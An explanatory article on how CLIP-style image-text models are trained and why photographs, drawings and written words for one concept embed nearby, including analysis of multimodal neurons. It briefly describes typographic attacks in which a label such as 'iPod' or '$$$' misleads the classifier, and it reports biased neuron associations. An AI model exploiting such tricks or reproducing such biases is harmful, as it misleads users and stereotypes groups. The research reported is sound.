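# How CLIP-Style Models Arrange Images and Text in a Shared Embedding Space

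## How CLIP-style models are trained and compared

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Both output vectors of the same length, so a program can measure how well a picture and a sentence match. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such networks have since become parts of larger systems. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) lists systems for image generation, video understanding and image segmentation, as well as vision-language models, which are language models that receive features from an image encoder and write text about the image.

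To compare a photograph of a dog on a beach with its caption, "a dog running on a beach", a CLIP-style model passes the pixels to an image encoder and the caption to a text encoder. Each encoder produces a vector, which has 512 numbers in a common mid-sized model, and the model then divides each vector by its length so that it has length one. The resulting vectors are the embeddings of the photograph and the caption. Both are points on the surface of a sphere in the same 512-dimensional space, called the shared space. Their dot product is the cosine similarity, which ranges from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Training raises the photograph's similarity to its own caption relative to its similarity to other captions. The two encoders share no weights, and their outputs are combined only in this dot product.

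### The two encoders

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language processing. It cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 14 times 14, or 196, patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's colour values into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a patch token. The network also places another learned vector, the class token, before the patch tokens. This token corresponds to no part of the image and collects information about the whole.

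The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size. Each layer has an attention part and a small two-layer network, the MLP. In the attention part several heads work in parallel. A head computes, for every token, a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, and the weights depend on how well the tokens match under a measure that the head has learned. Information from the patches reaches the class token in this way. The MLP processes each token separately. Neither part replaces a token's vector: each adds its output to what is already there. After *L* layers the class token's state is therefore a running sum,

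$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $z_0$ is the starting vector, $a_l$ the output of the attention heads in layer *l*, and $m_l$ the output of the MLP. A normalisation step and a linear projection carry this sum into the shared space. Because the state is a sum, researchers can take it apart and ask how much a given layer or head contributed to the embedding of an image.

CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer. The system lowercases the caption, splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, and takes the final state at an end-of-text marker (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). A second linear projection maps that state into the shared space. In the standard mid-sized version, the image encoder has 86 million parameters and the text encoder has 63 million.

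### The contrastive loss and its temperature

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a network to predict the words of each image's caption. This was slow because many captions can suit one image. They then switched to the easier task of picking which caption in a batch belongs to which image, and measured a fourfold gain in efficiency over their best word-predicting baseline. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768.

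The loss for this task is the symmetric form of InfoNCE. Let a batch hold *N* pairs, let $x_i$ be the unit-length embedding of image *i* and $y_j$ that of caption *j*, and write $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ for their cosine similarity. With temperature $\tau$, a positive number, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

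The first fraction is a softmax over captions and gives the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*. The second is a softmax over images and gives the probability of the right image for caption *i*. The loss approaches zero as the probabilities of the right answers approach 1, and equals log *N* when every answer is equally likely.

A made-up batch of three image-caption pairs illustrates the effect of the temperature. The first caption describes a dog on a beach, the second a dog on grass, and the third a bowl of soup.

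| Image | Similarity to the three captions | Probabilities at τ = 1 | Probabilities at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.30, 0.27, 0.15 | 0.353, 0.343, 0.304 | 0.953, 0.047, under 0.001 |
| Dog on grass | 0.28, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.347, 0.351, 0.302 | 0.269, 0.731, under 0.001 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.12, 0.13, 0.31 | 0.311, 0.314, 0.376 | under 0.001, under 0.001, over 0.999 |

Dividing the beach photograph's similarities by a temperature of 0.01 gives 30, 27 and 15. The right caption scores 3 higher than the grass caption, so its probability is e³, or about 20, times as large. At temperature 1, the difference is only 0.03 and the ratio is 1.03. The loss over both directions is 0.10 at temperature 0.01 and 1.02 at temperature 1, barely below the 1.10 from pure guessing. Temperature 1 would work far worse in a batch of 32,768. Even if a true pair reached similarity 1 and every mismatch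 fell to -1, the right caption would get a probability of about 0.02 percent.

Temperature also affects how much each wrong caption contributes to training. For one image, the derivative of its loss term with respect to the similarity of a wrong caption is that caption's probability divided by τ. At temperature 1, the grass and soup captions produce about equal gradients for the beach photograph. At 0.01, the gradient from the grass caption is more than 100,000 times that from the soup caption, so training concentrates on near misses. This is a problem when a near miss is also correct, because the loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong. A caption that said only "a dog" would fit both dog photographs but count as wrong for one of them.

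CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and, to keep training stable, capped the factor that scales the similarities at 100, so the temperature could not fall below 0.01. It ended at that minimum, the value reported in *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026).

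The softmax loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so raising or lowering every similarity in the batch by the same amount would not change it. This matters for the geometry because a true pair with a similarity of only 0.30 can still get the highest probability, as long as the mismatched pairs it is compared with have lower similarities.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax in their model, SigLIP, with a separate yes-or-no question for every image-caption combination. The probability that image *i* and caption *j* belong together is

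$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t\,s_{ij} + b)}},$$

where *t* plays the role of 1/τ and *b* is a learned bias. Training starts with *t* = 10 and *b* = -10, so a combination with similarity 0 begins at about 1 in 22,000, close to the true share of matches in a large batch. No combination needs to wait for a sum over the others, which saves memory. In their tests the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the softmax with batches below about 16,000 pairs. The advantage shrank as batches grew, and both losses stopped gaining much beyond about 32,000 when they trained only a text encoder against fixed image embeddings. With both encoders in training, the softmax needed 98,000 pairs to reach its best result and still did not pass the sigmoid loss.

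### Zero-shot classification

Once the two encoders share a space, they can classify images into categories without training examples of those categories. To sort pictures of pets by breed, a user writes one sentence per breed, such as "A photo of a beagle", and runs each through the text encoder. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted breed is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. A softmax over the classes turns the similarities into probabilities. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), users of SigLIP typically apply a softmax here too, although SigLIP is trained without one. The bias *b* then has no effect because it is the same for every class.

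Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder in this procedure as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from words. Their best model reached 76.2 percent on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. That equalled the original ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP used. The result depends partly on how the class names are phrased. A name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" is both a bird and a machine and ImageNet has a class for each, and single-word captions were rare in the training data. Writing "A photo of a" in front of the class name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. The model was weak at classifying satellite images, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. The softmax covers only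 the listed classes, so a picture that fits none of them still gets one of their labels.

### Alignment and uniformity

Accuracy on a test gives little information about how the embeddings lie on the sphere. The most common measures for that come from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They considered an encoder *f* and pairs of inputs that ought to match, for instance two crops of one photograph. Alignment is the average distance between the members of such a pair, raised to a chosen power α:

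$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{matching}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}.$$

Lower is better, but an encoder could reach a perfect zero by sending every input to one point. Uniformity penalises exactly that. For inputs *x* and *y* drawn independently, with a constant *t* > 0 (unrelated to SigLIP's *t*), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}.$$

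This equals zero, its worst value, when all points coincide, and it is lowest when they cover the sphere evenly.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit, the contrastive loss, minus a constant that depends only on batch size, approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second if some encoder can achieve it. No encoder can achieve both with a finite dataset, so in practice minimising the loss involves a trade-off between them.

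Their proof covers a single encoder that processes both members of a pair. Mager and colleagues point out that with two encoders, as in CLIP-style models, nothing guarantees that matching inputs land in the same region. In the worked batch, the beach photograph's own caption gets a probability of 95 percent even though their similarity is only 0.30, which for unit vectors means a squared distance of 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. In trained models, image and text embeddings do occupy separate regions, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap.

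The two measures are still useful for describing models. Char and colleagues trained 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders on collections of roughly 3 and 12 million captioned images. A larger text encoder spread the embeddings more evenly but left matching pairs further apart, and past a certain size zero-shot accuracy usually fell. They traced this fall to overfitting in the text encoder, and corrected it by regularising only the text encoder more strongly. One combination matched the standard mid-sized model with 55 percent fewer parameters. Their collections are much smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs, so the best sizes may well differ in full-scale training.

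### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

The 2021 CLIP model is now used mostly as a baseline. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, which keeps the sigmoid loss and adds other training tasks: writing captions, locating the objects that a phrase refers to and, in the last fifth of training, predicting the features of hidden patches. The training data cover 109 languages. SigLIP 2 uses an extra attention step, called attention pooling, to combine the patch tokens into one vector, and has no class token.

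Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, relying almost entirely on the contrastive loss, with larger batches, a gradual increase in image resolution and a later training stage on captioned video. The encoder uses attention pooling but keeps the class token as one of its inputs. By the team's own measurements, the largest version beats SigLIP 2 on zero-shot image tasks. They also found that the best features for other uses, such as answering questions or estimating depth, come from intermediate layers rather than the output. Meta's MetaCLIP 2, also from 2025, continues a family of encoders known for its method of selecting training pairs.

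In an independent comparison from October 2026, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues connected 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. SigLIP 2 had the best average with two of the language models and MetaCLIP 2 with the third. SigLIP 2's margin over the original CLIP depends heavily on resolution. With the language model Qwen2.5, the large CLIP encoder averaged 49.8, while the large SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 50.8 with the same number of image patches, 256, and 54.5 with 1,024. Each pairing had only one training run, so a one-point difference could be chance. An encoder can improve a great deal at matching images to class names but only a little when used with a language model. On zero-shot ImageNet classification, Tschannen and colleagues report 75.5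 percent for the same CLIP encoder and 82.5 percent for the same SigLIP 2 encoder, again with 256 patches each.

### Two routes for a word

A CLIP-style model can receive a word through either of its encoders. The text encoder can take the typed word "dog", and the image encoder can take a photo of a sign with "dog" painted on it.

A CLIP-style model can receive a word as text or as part of an image. If the word is text, the system converts its characters into entries from a vocabulary, and a common word usually becomes the same single entry every time. CLIP and SigLIP 2 both convert text to lower case first, so "STOP" and "stop" are identical inputs. If the word is in an image, the image encoder receives patches of pixels, which vary with the typeface, size and angle of the writing and with whether the letters are capitals. The encoder has no built-in way to identify which patches contain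 letters. It can only learn to connect the shapes with a meaning from training images whose captions relate to the writing in them. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP does learn to recognise written text to some extent, without a training set made for that purpose.

Both routes end in the shared space, so cosine similarity can measure how close the embedding of the photographed sign is to that of the typed word "dog", or to that of a photograph of an actual dog with no writing in it.

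## Why photographs, drawings, symbols and words for one thing land close together

The contrastive loss compares images with captions but never with other images, so training can bring a photograph and a cartoon of a spider together only through the captions people write for them. For an idealised model, a short derivation from the loss gives the similarity of every image to every caption.

### The similarity that minimises the loss

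Let *p(x, y)* be the probability that a random training pair consists of image *x* and caption *y*, and let *p(x)* and *p(y)* be the probabilities of the image and the caption separately. In a batch of *N* pairs, the caption paired with image *x* is drawn from *p(y|x)*, the distribution of captions for that image. The other *N* − 1 captions came with other images and are drawn from *p(y)*.

Suppose someone knew all these probabilities and had to guess which caption belongs to *x*. If caption *j* is the right one, the probability of seeing this set of captions is $p(y_j|x)$ multiplied by $p(y_k)$ for each of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

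$$P(\text{caption } j \text{ is right}) = \frac{r(x,y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x,y_k)}, \qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

No guesser can do better on average, so the half of the loss that concerns captions is lowest when the model's softmax gives these same probabilities. For that, $e^{s(x,y)/\tau}$ must equal *r(x, y)* times a factor that is the same for every caption, though it may vary from image to image. The other half of the loss, in which the model picks an image for a caption, needs a factor that is the same for every image. Only a single constant meets both conditions. Taking logarithms gives

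$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + c.$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) presents this result for the limit of an infinitely large batch, where no other similarity function can achieve a lower loss. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) derives the same optimum for a clustering method.

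SigLIP's yes-or-no loss has nearly the same optimum. Each image in a batch has one matching caption and *N* − 1 mismatched ones, so the best value of *ts + b* is the PMI minus log(*N* − 1). For a batch of 32,768, log(*N* − 1) is 10.4, close in magnitude to SigLIP's initial bias of −10.

For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and one caption, *p(y)* and *c* cancel:

$$s(x_1,y)-s(x_2,y)=\tau\,\log\frac{p(y|x_1)}{p(y|x_2)}.$$

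If every caption is equally probable for two images, the images have the same similarity to every text. The difference between their embeddings is then perpendicular to all text embeddings. If the text embeddings span the shared space, this difference must be zero, so the two images have the same embedding. Otherwise, their embeddings can still differ in directions that no text uses. By the same argument, two captions written for the same images have the same similarity to every image.

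The temperature shrinks any differences in cosine similarity. At CLIP's final value of 0.01, a caption that is ten times as probable for one image as for another has a cosine similarity only 0.023 higher with the first image.

### Three pictures of a spider

The table below applies the formula to a photograph of a spider, a cartoon spider, and a picture showing only the written word "spider". All the probabilities are invented. Each cell gives the caption's probability for that picture, followed in brackets by the optimal cosine similarity at temperature 0.01. The constant is set so that a caption at chance level gets a similarity of 0.200. Unlisted captions make up the remaining probability.

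| Caption | Share of all captions | Photograph | Cartoon | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a spider" | 0.001 | 0.40 (0.260) | 0.40 (0.260) | 0.20 (0.253) |
| "a photo of a spider" | 0.0005 | 0.20 (0.260) | 0.001 (0.207) | 0.0005 (0.200) |
| "a drawing of a spider" | 0.0005 | 0.001 (0.207) | 0.20 (0.260) | 0.0005 (0.200) |
| "the word spider" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 (0.200) | 0.0001 (0.200) | 0.10 (0.269) |
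| "a bowl of soup" | 0.001 | 0.00001 (0.154) | 0.00001 (0.154) | 0.00001 (0.154) |

The photograph and the cartoon have the same similarity to "a spider", and the written word is only 0.007 lower, although it looks nothing like the animal. The word scores this high because people often copy the writing in an image into its caption. All three pictures are equally far from the soup caption. Across thousands of captions about webs, insects, kitchens and cars, the three would mostly have similar scores, which places them near each other.

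The middle rows show why their embeddings do not coincide. Some captions include "a drawing of" or "a photo of", and the image encoder must keep some information about style to match them. The cartoon's embedding needs a component that raises its similarity to texts about drawings, and so does the embedding of a cartoon dog. If no caption mentioned style, the optimum would give a photograph and a drawing of the same thing the same similarities to all texts.

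The formula covers only similarities between images and texts, and the constant does not determine their overall level. Saying that the typed caption "a spider" is close to these pictures therefore means only that it ranks above other captions for them.

### Where real encoders fall short of the optimum

The derivation allows any similarity function, but a real model must compute similarities as dot products of short vectors. The PMI values for all possible images and captions form a table, with a row for each image and a column for each caption. This table may have a rank above 512, but dot products of 512-number vectors can only produce a table of rank 512 or less, so the encoders have to approximate it. Uesaka and colleagues add that training may fail to find even the best approximation, because the optimisation problem is not convex.

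They also question whether a single point suits a broad concept. The caption "a photo of dogs" fits far more images than "a photo of poodles", and a poodle photograph should match both. Because every vector has length one, an encoder cannot use length to show how broad a caption is. They propose representing each input by several weighted points.

*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) contains a more basic objection.

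One objection is that useful embeddings need not capture pointwise mutual information (PMI), because the PMI of a pair that never occurs is minus infinity, while cosine similarity cannot fall below −1. This limit is loose at CLIP's final temperature, because dividing by 0.01 stretches the range of similarities to between −100 and 100, enough to make a mismatch negligible in the softmax. The objection therefore affects the exact values for pairs that never occur more than the ranking of plausible captions.

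Small errors in similarity can still matter. Uesaka and colleagues prove that if scaled similarities differ from the optimum by at most Δ, the loss of a classifier built from the text embeddings changes by at most 2Δ. At temperature 0.01, an error of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes Δ equal to 1. The bound on the change in loss is then 2, while guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9.

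The distribution *p(y|x)* describes what people on the web write next to an image, including shop names, jokes and file names, and most captions leave out most of what the image contains. A typical training image comes with only one caption, so the model has to estimate this distribution by generalising from similar images. A cartoon spider can land near a photograph of a spider only if the encoder has learned features that connect the two, which may depend on how many drawings the training data included.

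### How much depends on drawings in the training data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP is accurate on unusual images. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on an unusual test set minus the accuracy expected there from ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score. Their test sets included ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of 200 classes.

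To separate the effect of captions from that of images, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained a CLIP-style model on this text and an ordinary classifier on the class labels of the same images. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. With full captions, the CLIP-style model reached 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet but only 2.7 percent on ImageNet-Sketch.

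A second comparison used 14.8 million more varied Flickr images. A CLIP-style model reached 37.9 percent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 percent on the unusual test sets. A model trained first on the images alone, and then on labels found by matching class names in about a ninth of the captions, reached 35.7 and 18.8 percent. Changes to the prompts and to the contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. Fang and colleagues concluded that it comes almost entirely from the variety of the training images. This is compatible with the derivation, because a class label shared by a photograph and a drawing has the same effect as a shared caption. Captions are more practical because the web already supplies them for images in every style.

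CLIP's varied training data could, however, include near-copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures. They took a deduplicated half of the collection, added ImageNet, and removed 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. Training CLIP without these images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would have reached about 14 percent.

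Near-copies therefore explain little, but millions of other drawings remained in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed those as well in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 7.9 percent of the deduplicated collection were renditions. They then trained CLIP-style models from scratch on 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets. Models trained only on natural images had 17.8 percent accuracy on renditions. When renditions replaced 16 million of the natural images, accuracy on renditions rose to 42.1 percent, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 39.7 to 38.6 percent.

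The model trained only on photographs still did far better than chance on renditions, so some of what it learned carries over to drawings. On most rendition tests, photograph-only models were about 40 percent as accurate as models trained on the same number of unfiltered images. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap.

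This evidence doesn't show whether a model needs to train on drawings of a thing to recognise it in drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling both the styles and the classes in the training data. They started with mostly natural images and added different combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches, keeping the datasets similar in size. They tested several styles in turn. The table gives the results for sketches, always from the same held-out group of classes.

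| Training images | Accuracy on the held-out sketch classes (percent) |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5 |
| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were among the possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not among the answers | 36.9 |
| Sketches of the tested classes included | 44.3 |

Training on other styles of drawing helped even without any sketches from the test collection. Adding sketches of only some classes could do slight harm, apparently because the model learned that any sketch belongs to one of those classes. When those classes were removed from the possible answers, the added sketches closed about half of the remaining gap. A drawing can land near photographs of the same thing if the model has been trained on photographs of that thing and on drawings of other things in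 the same style, but direct examples still work better. In these experiments CLIP-style models also did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures, so captions may help more directly than Fang and colleagues found.

Kempf and colleagues also tested the effect of style captions directly. Half of their captions for drawings named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", and half were neutral, as in "an image of a dog". With this mixture, the embeddings of quick doodles formed a group separate from all other images. When every caption was neutral, the doodles moved in among the other images, as the derivation predicts. Yet accuracy on classes the model had never seen as doodles was only 0.7 percent with neutral captions and 1.7 percent with mixed ones. For classes it had seen as doodles, accuracy was 46.2 and 50.7 percent. The encoder's intermediate layers also still used partly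 different units for doodles than for other images. Shared captions can therefore bring familiar pictures together at the output without giving the encoder features that work for new ones.

There is less evidence on symbols because none of these experiments scores logos, icons or emoji separately. The nearest category is clip art, which Kempf and colleagues' models classified correctly 27.4 percent of the time when trained without clip art and 36.6 percent when their training included clip art of the tested classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treated pictures that consist mainly of text as ambiguous and left them out of both their natural and rendition sets. One testable prediction of the derivation is that the embedding of a picture of Apple's logo should lie closer to photographs of laptops than to photographs of fruit, because people who caption the logo mostly mention the company or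 its products.

### Convergence without paired data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival account in which captions play a smaller role. It proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one statistical model of reality as they grow and improve. If so, an image encoder and a language model would come to arrange things in similar ways without ever seeing a captioned image, and paired training would mainly speed up this convergence.

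To compare separately trained models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the share of image-caption pairs that the two lists have in common, so 1 means identical neighbourhoods and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, and more detailed captions raised the agreement. The highest score was 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a real difference. CLIP's image encoders agreed with language models more than encoders trained on images alone did. Fine-tuning the CLIP encoders on ImageNet classes reduced the agreement, so training with captions seems to contribute to it.

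Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument also uses PMI, but within one kind of data. They consider a contrastive learner that treats observations close together in time as matching pairs, and show that its best dot product for two observations is their PMI plus a constant. If each event in the world produced exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events shared either, images would occur together with the same probabilities as the sentences for the same events. A learner trained on the images and one trained on the sentences would then arrive at the same similarities. This assumption is false for ordinary captions, since "a spider" fits millions of different images. They acknowledge this and suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

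The later evidence is mixed. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models trained on separate data share semantic distinctions that also match human judgments. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in global structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

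*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges even the agreement about neighbours. A collection of 1,024 images contains few cars, so two models can easily pick the same ones as the nearest neighbours of a car photograph. Among millions of images, a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the test gets stricter as the collection grows, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement. The score between vision and language models held steady when the test compared the nearest one percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad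 categories but arrange the members of each differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not remove the difference.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. Agreement fell to about 5 percent when the similarities themselves had to match closely, not only the choice of neighbours. A high score on some measures may also have little to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers only language models, untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure and trained ones scored 0.612. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models converge but disputes what they converge on. Across 58 models covering three kinds of data, it reports that the other models move towards the arrangement found in language models, though its explanation is an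 interpretation and not a proof.

Even complete convergence would not create a shared space. Two models can have identical similarities among their own vectors while one set is a rotated copy of the other, which makes dot products between the two sets meaningless. CLIP's training prevents this mismatch because it takes dot products across the two encoders. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) suggests that a rotation applied after training might achieve much of the same alignment. For each word or image class, it uses the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to output that word or class. It finds that a single rotation mostly aligns these directions across language and vision models. Adding a word's rotated direction to some of the patch tokens in a vision-language model changed the object that the model reported in that part of the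 image. However, that model had already learned from images paired with text, so this result is weaker evidence that models converge without such pairs.

A picture of the written word "spider" distinguishes the two accounts most clearly. Training on captions directly encourages a model to place this picture near a photograph of a spider when both come with the word "spider". Little would bring the two pictures together in a vision model trained without text, and agreement on broad categories would more naturally group the written word with other pictures of writing.

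## Neurons that respond to one concept in many forms

CLIP's image encoder contains units that respond to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) named these units multimodal neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They found such neurons in every CLIP model they examined and concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized model whose image encoder is a ResNet, a kind of convolutional network, rather than a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, each producing one number per position. A neuron here is one such filter. The last convolutional layer of RN50x4, where most of the findings come from, has about 2,560 of them. An attention step then pools all the positions into the image's embedding. Because the neurons belong to the image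 encoder, they respond to text only when it appears in an image.

Training on captions probably explains much of this behaviour. Goh and colleagues found neurons that seemed similar in an earlier version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to predict captions without the contrastive loss. By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographed faces but barely to drawings of faces or to text. These comparisons cover only selected neurons, but they agree with the earlier argument that captions bring a picture of a word close to photographs of the thing it names.

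### How to identify a neuron's concept

Researchers have to work out what a neuron responds to by finding what raises its activation across many images. One method, feature visualization, adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the activation as far as possible. For a neuron that responds to faces, logos and words, this tends to produce either a jumble or just one of the three. Goh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the network's lower layers to recognise a theme, such as text or faces, and used it to steer the optimisation towards that theme. They could then produce a separate picture for each kind of image that activates the neuron.

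They also collected the dataset images that activated each neuron most, and rendered English words as pictures to find the words that activated it most. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 percent to be interpretable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent. Another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6 percent.

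The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of it, because most of its activations are much weaker. For a few neurons, the team divided the range of activations into equal steps and sampled images at each step. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations, including more than 400 images for a neuron associated with East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced that neuron's strongest activations. At medium levels, which are far more common, it seemed to respond mostly to the ethnicity of the people shown.

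### People, money, places and emotions

The Spider-Man neuron responds to the hero in costume, drawings of him, spider-themed icons, spiders and the written word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the same films and comics. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI described it as a finance neuron in a post about the research. Adding such strings to a photograph of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank, just as a paper label reading "iPod" can change how the model classifies an apple.

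Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to local architecture, clothing, wildlife and public figures. Many also respond to their region on an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4 percent of the neurons are region neurons, or up to 8 percent under a looser definition. Coverage is uneven, since RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, about 4 percent of its region neurons, although Africa has about 15 percent of the world's population.

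Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language, drawings and words. One for happiness responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. There are far fewer of these neurons than English words for emotions, so the model has to combine them. To find the combinations, the team calculated which image neurons contributed most to a match with the text embeddings of sentences such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. Because the calculation simplified the attention step, they checked it by artificially raising the top neuron's activation on a blank image, which increased the image's match with the corresponding emotion word.

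The team studied the Donald Trump neuron most closely. Trump was the only person they found a neuron for in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images and measured the neuron's activation on each in standard deviations from zero. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. The neuron responded to caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

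Some images of civil rights movements had negative values. To check this, the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each without looking at their activations. These scored roughly between -3 and -6. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were consistently at -4 or below, while a picture of black teenagers raising their fists scored only -2.5. The layer ends with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the pooling step receives zero from this neuron for every image with a negative score.

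The 90 percent figure means that a very strong activation is good evidence of a link to Trump, but it does not measure how often pictures of Trump produce one. To test that, the team collected photographs of public figures giving speeches and compared the neuron's activations for each person. Trump's photographs activated it most strongly.

Other neurons contain associations that could harm people. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron (1895) associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI also found a related bias across sets of neurons. The team turned words into pictures, recorded the activations for each, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of words have in common. The resulting activations for "terrorist" had a cosine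 similarity of 0.52 with those for "Muslims", higher than with those for any other word that did not contain "terror".

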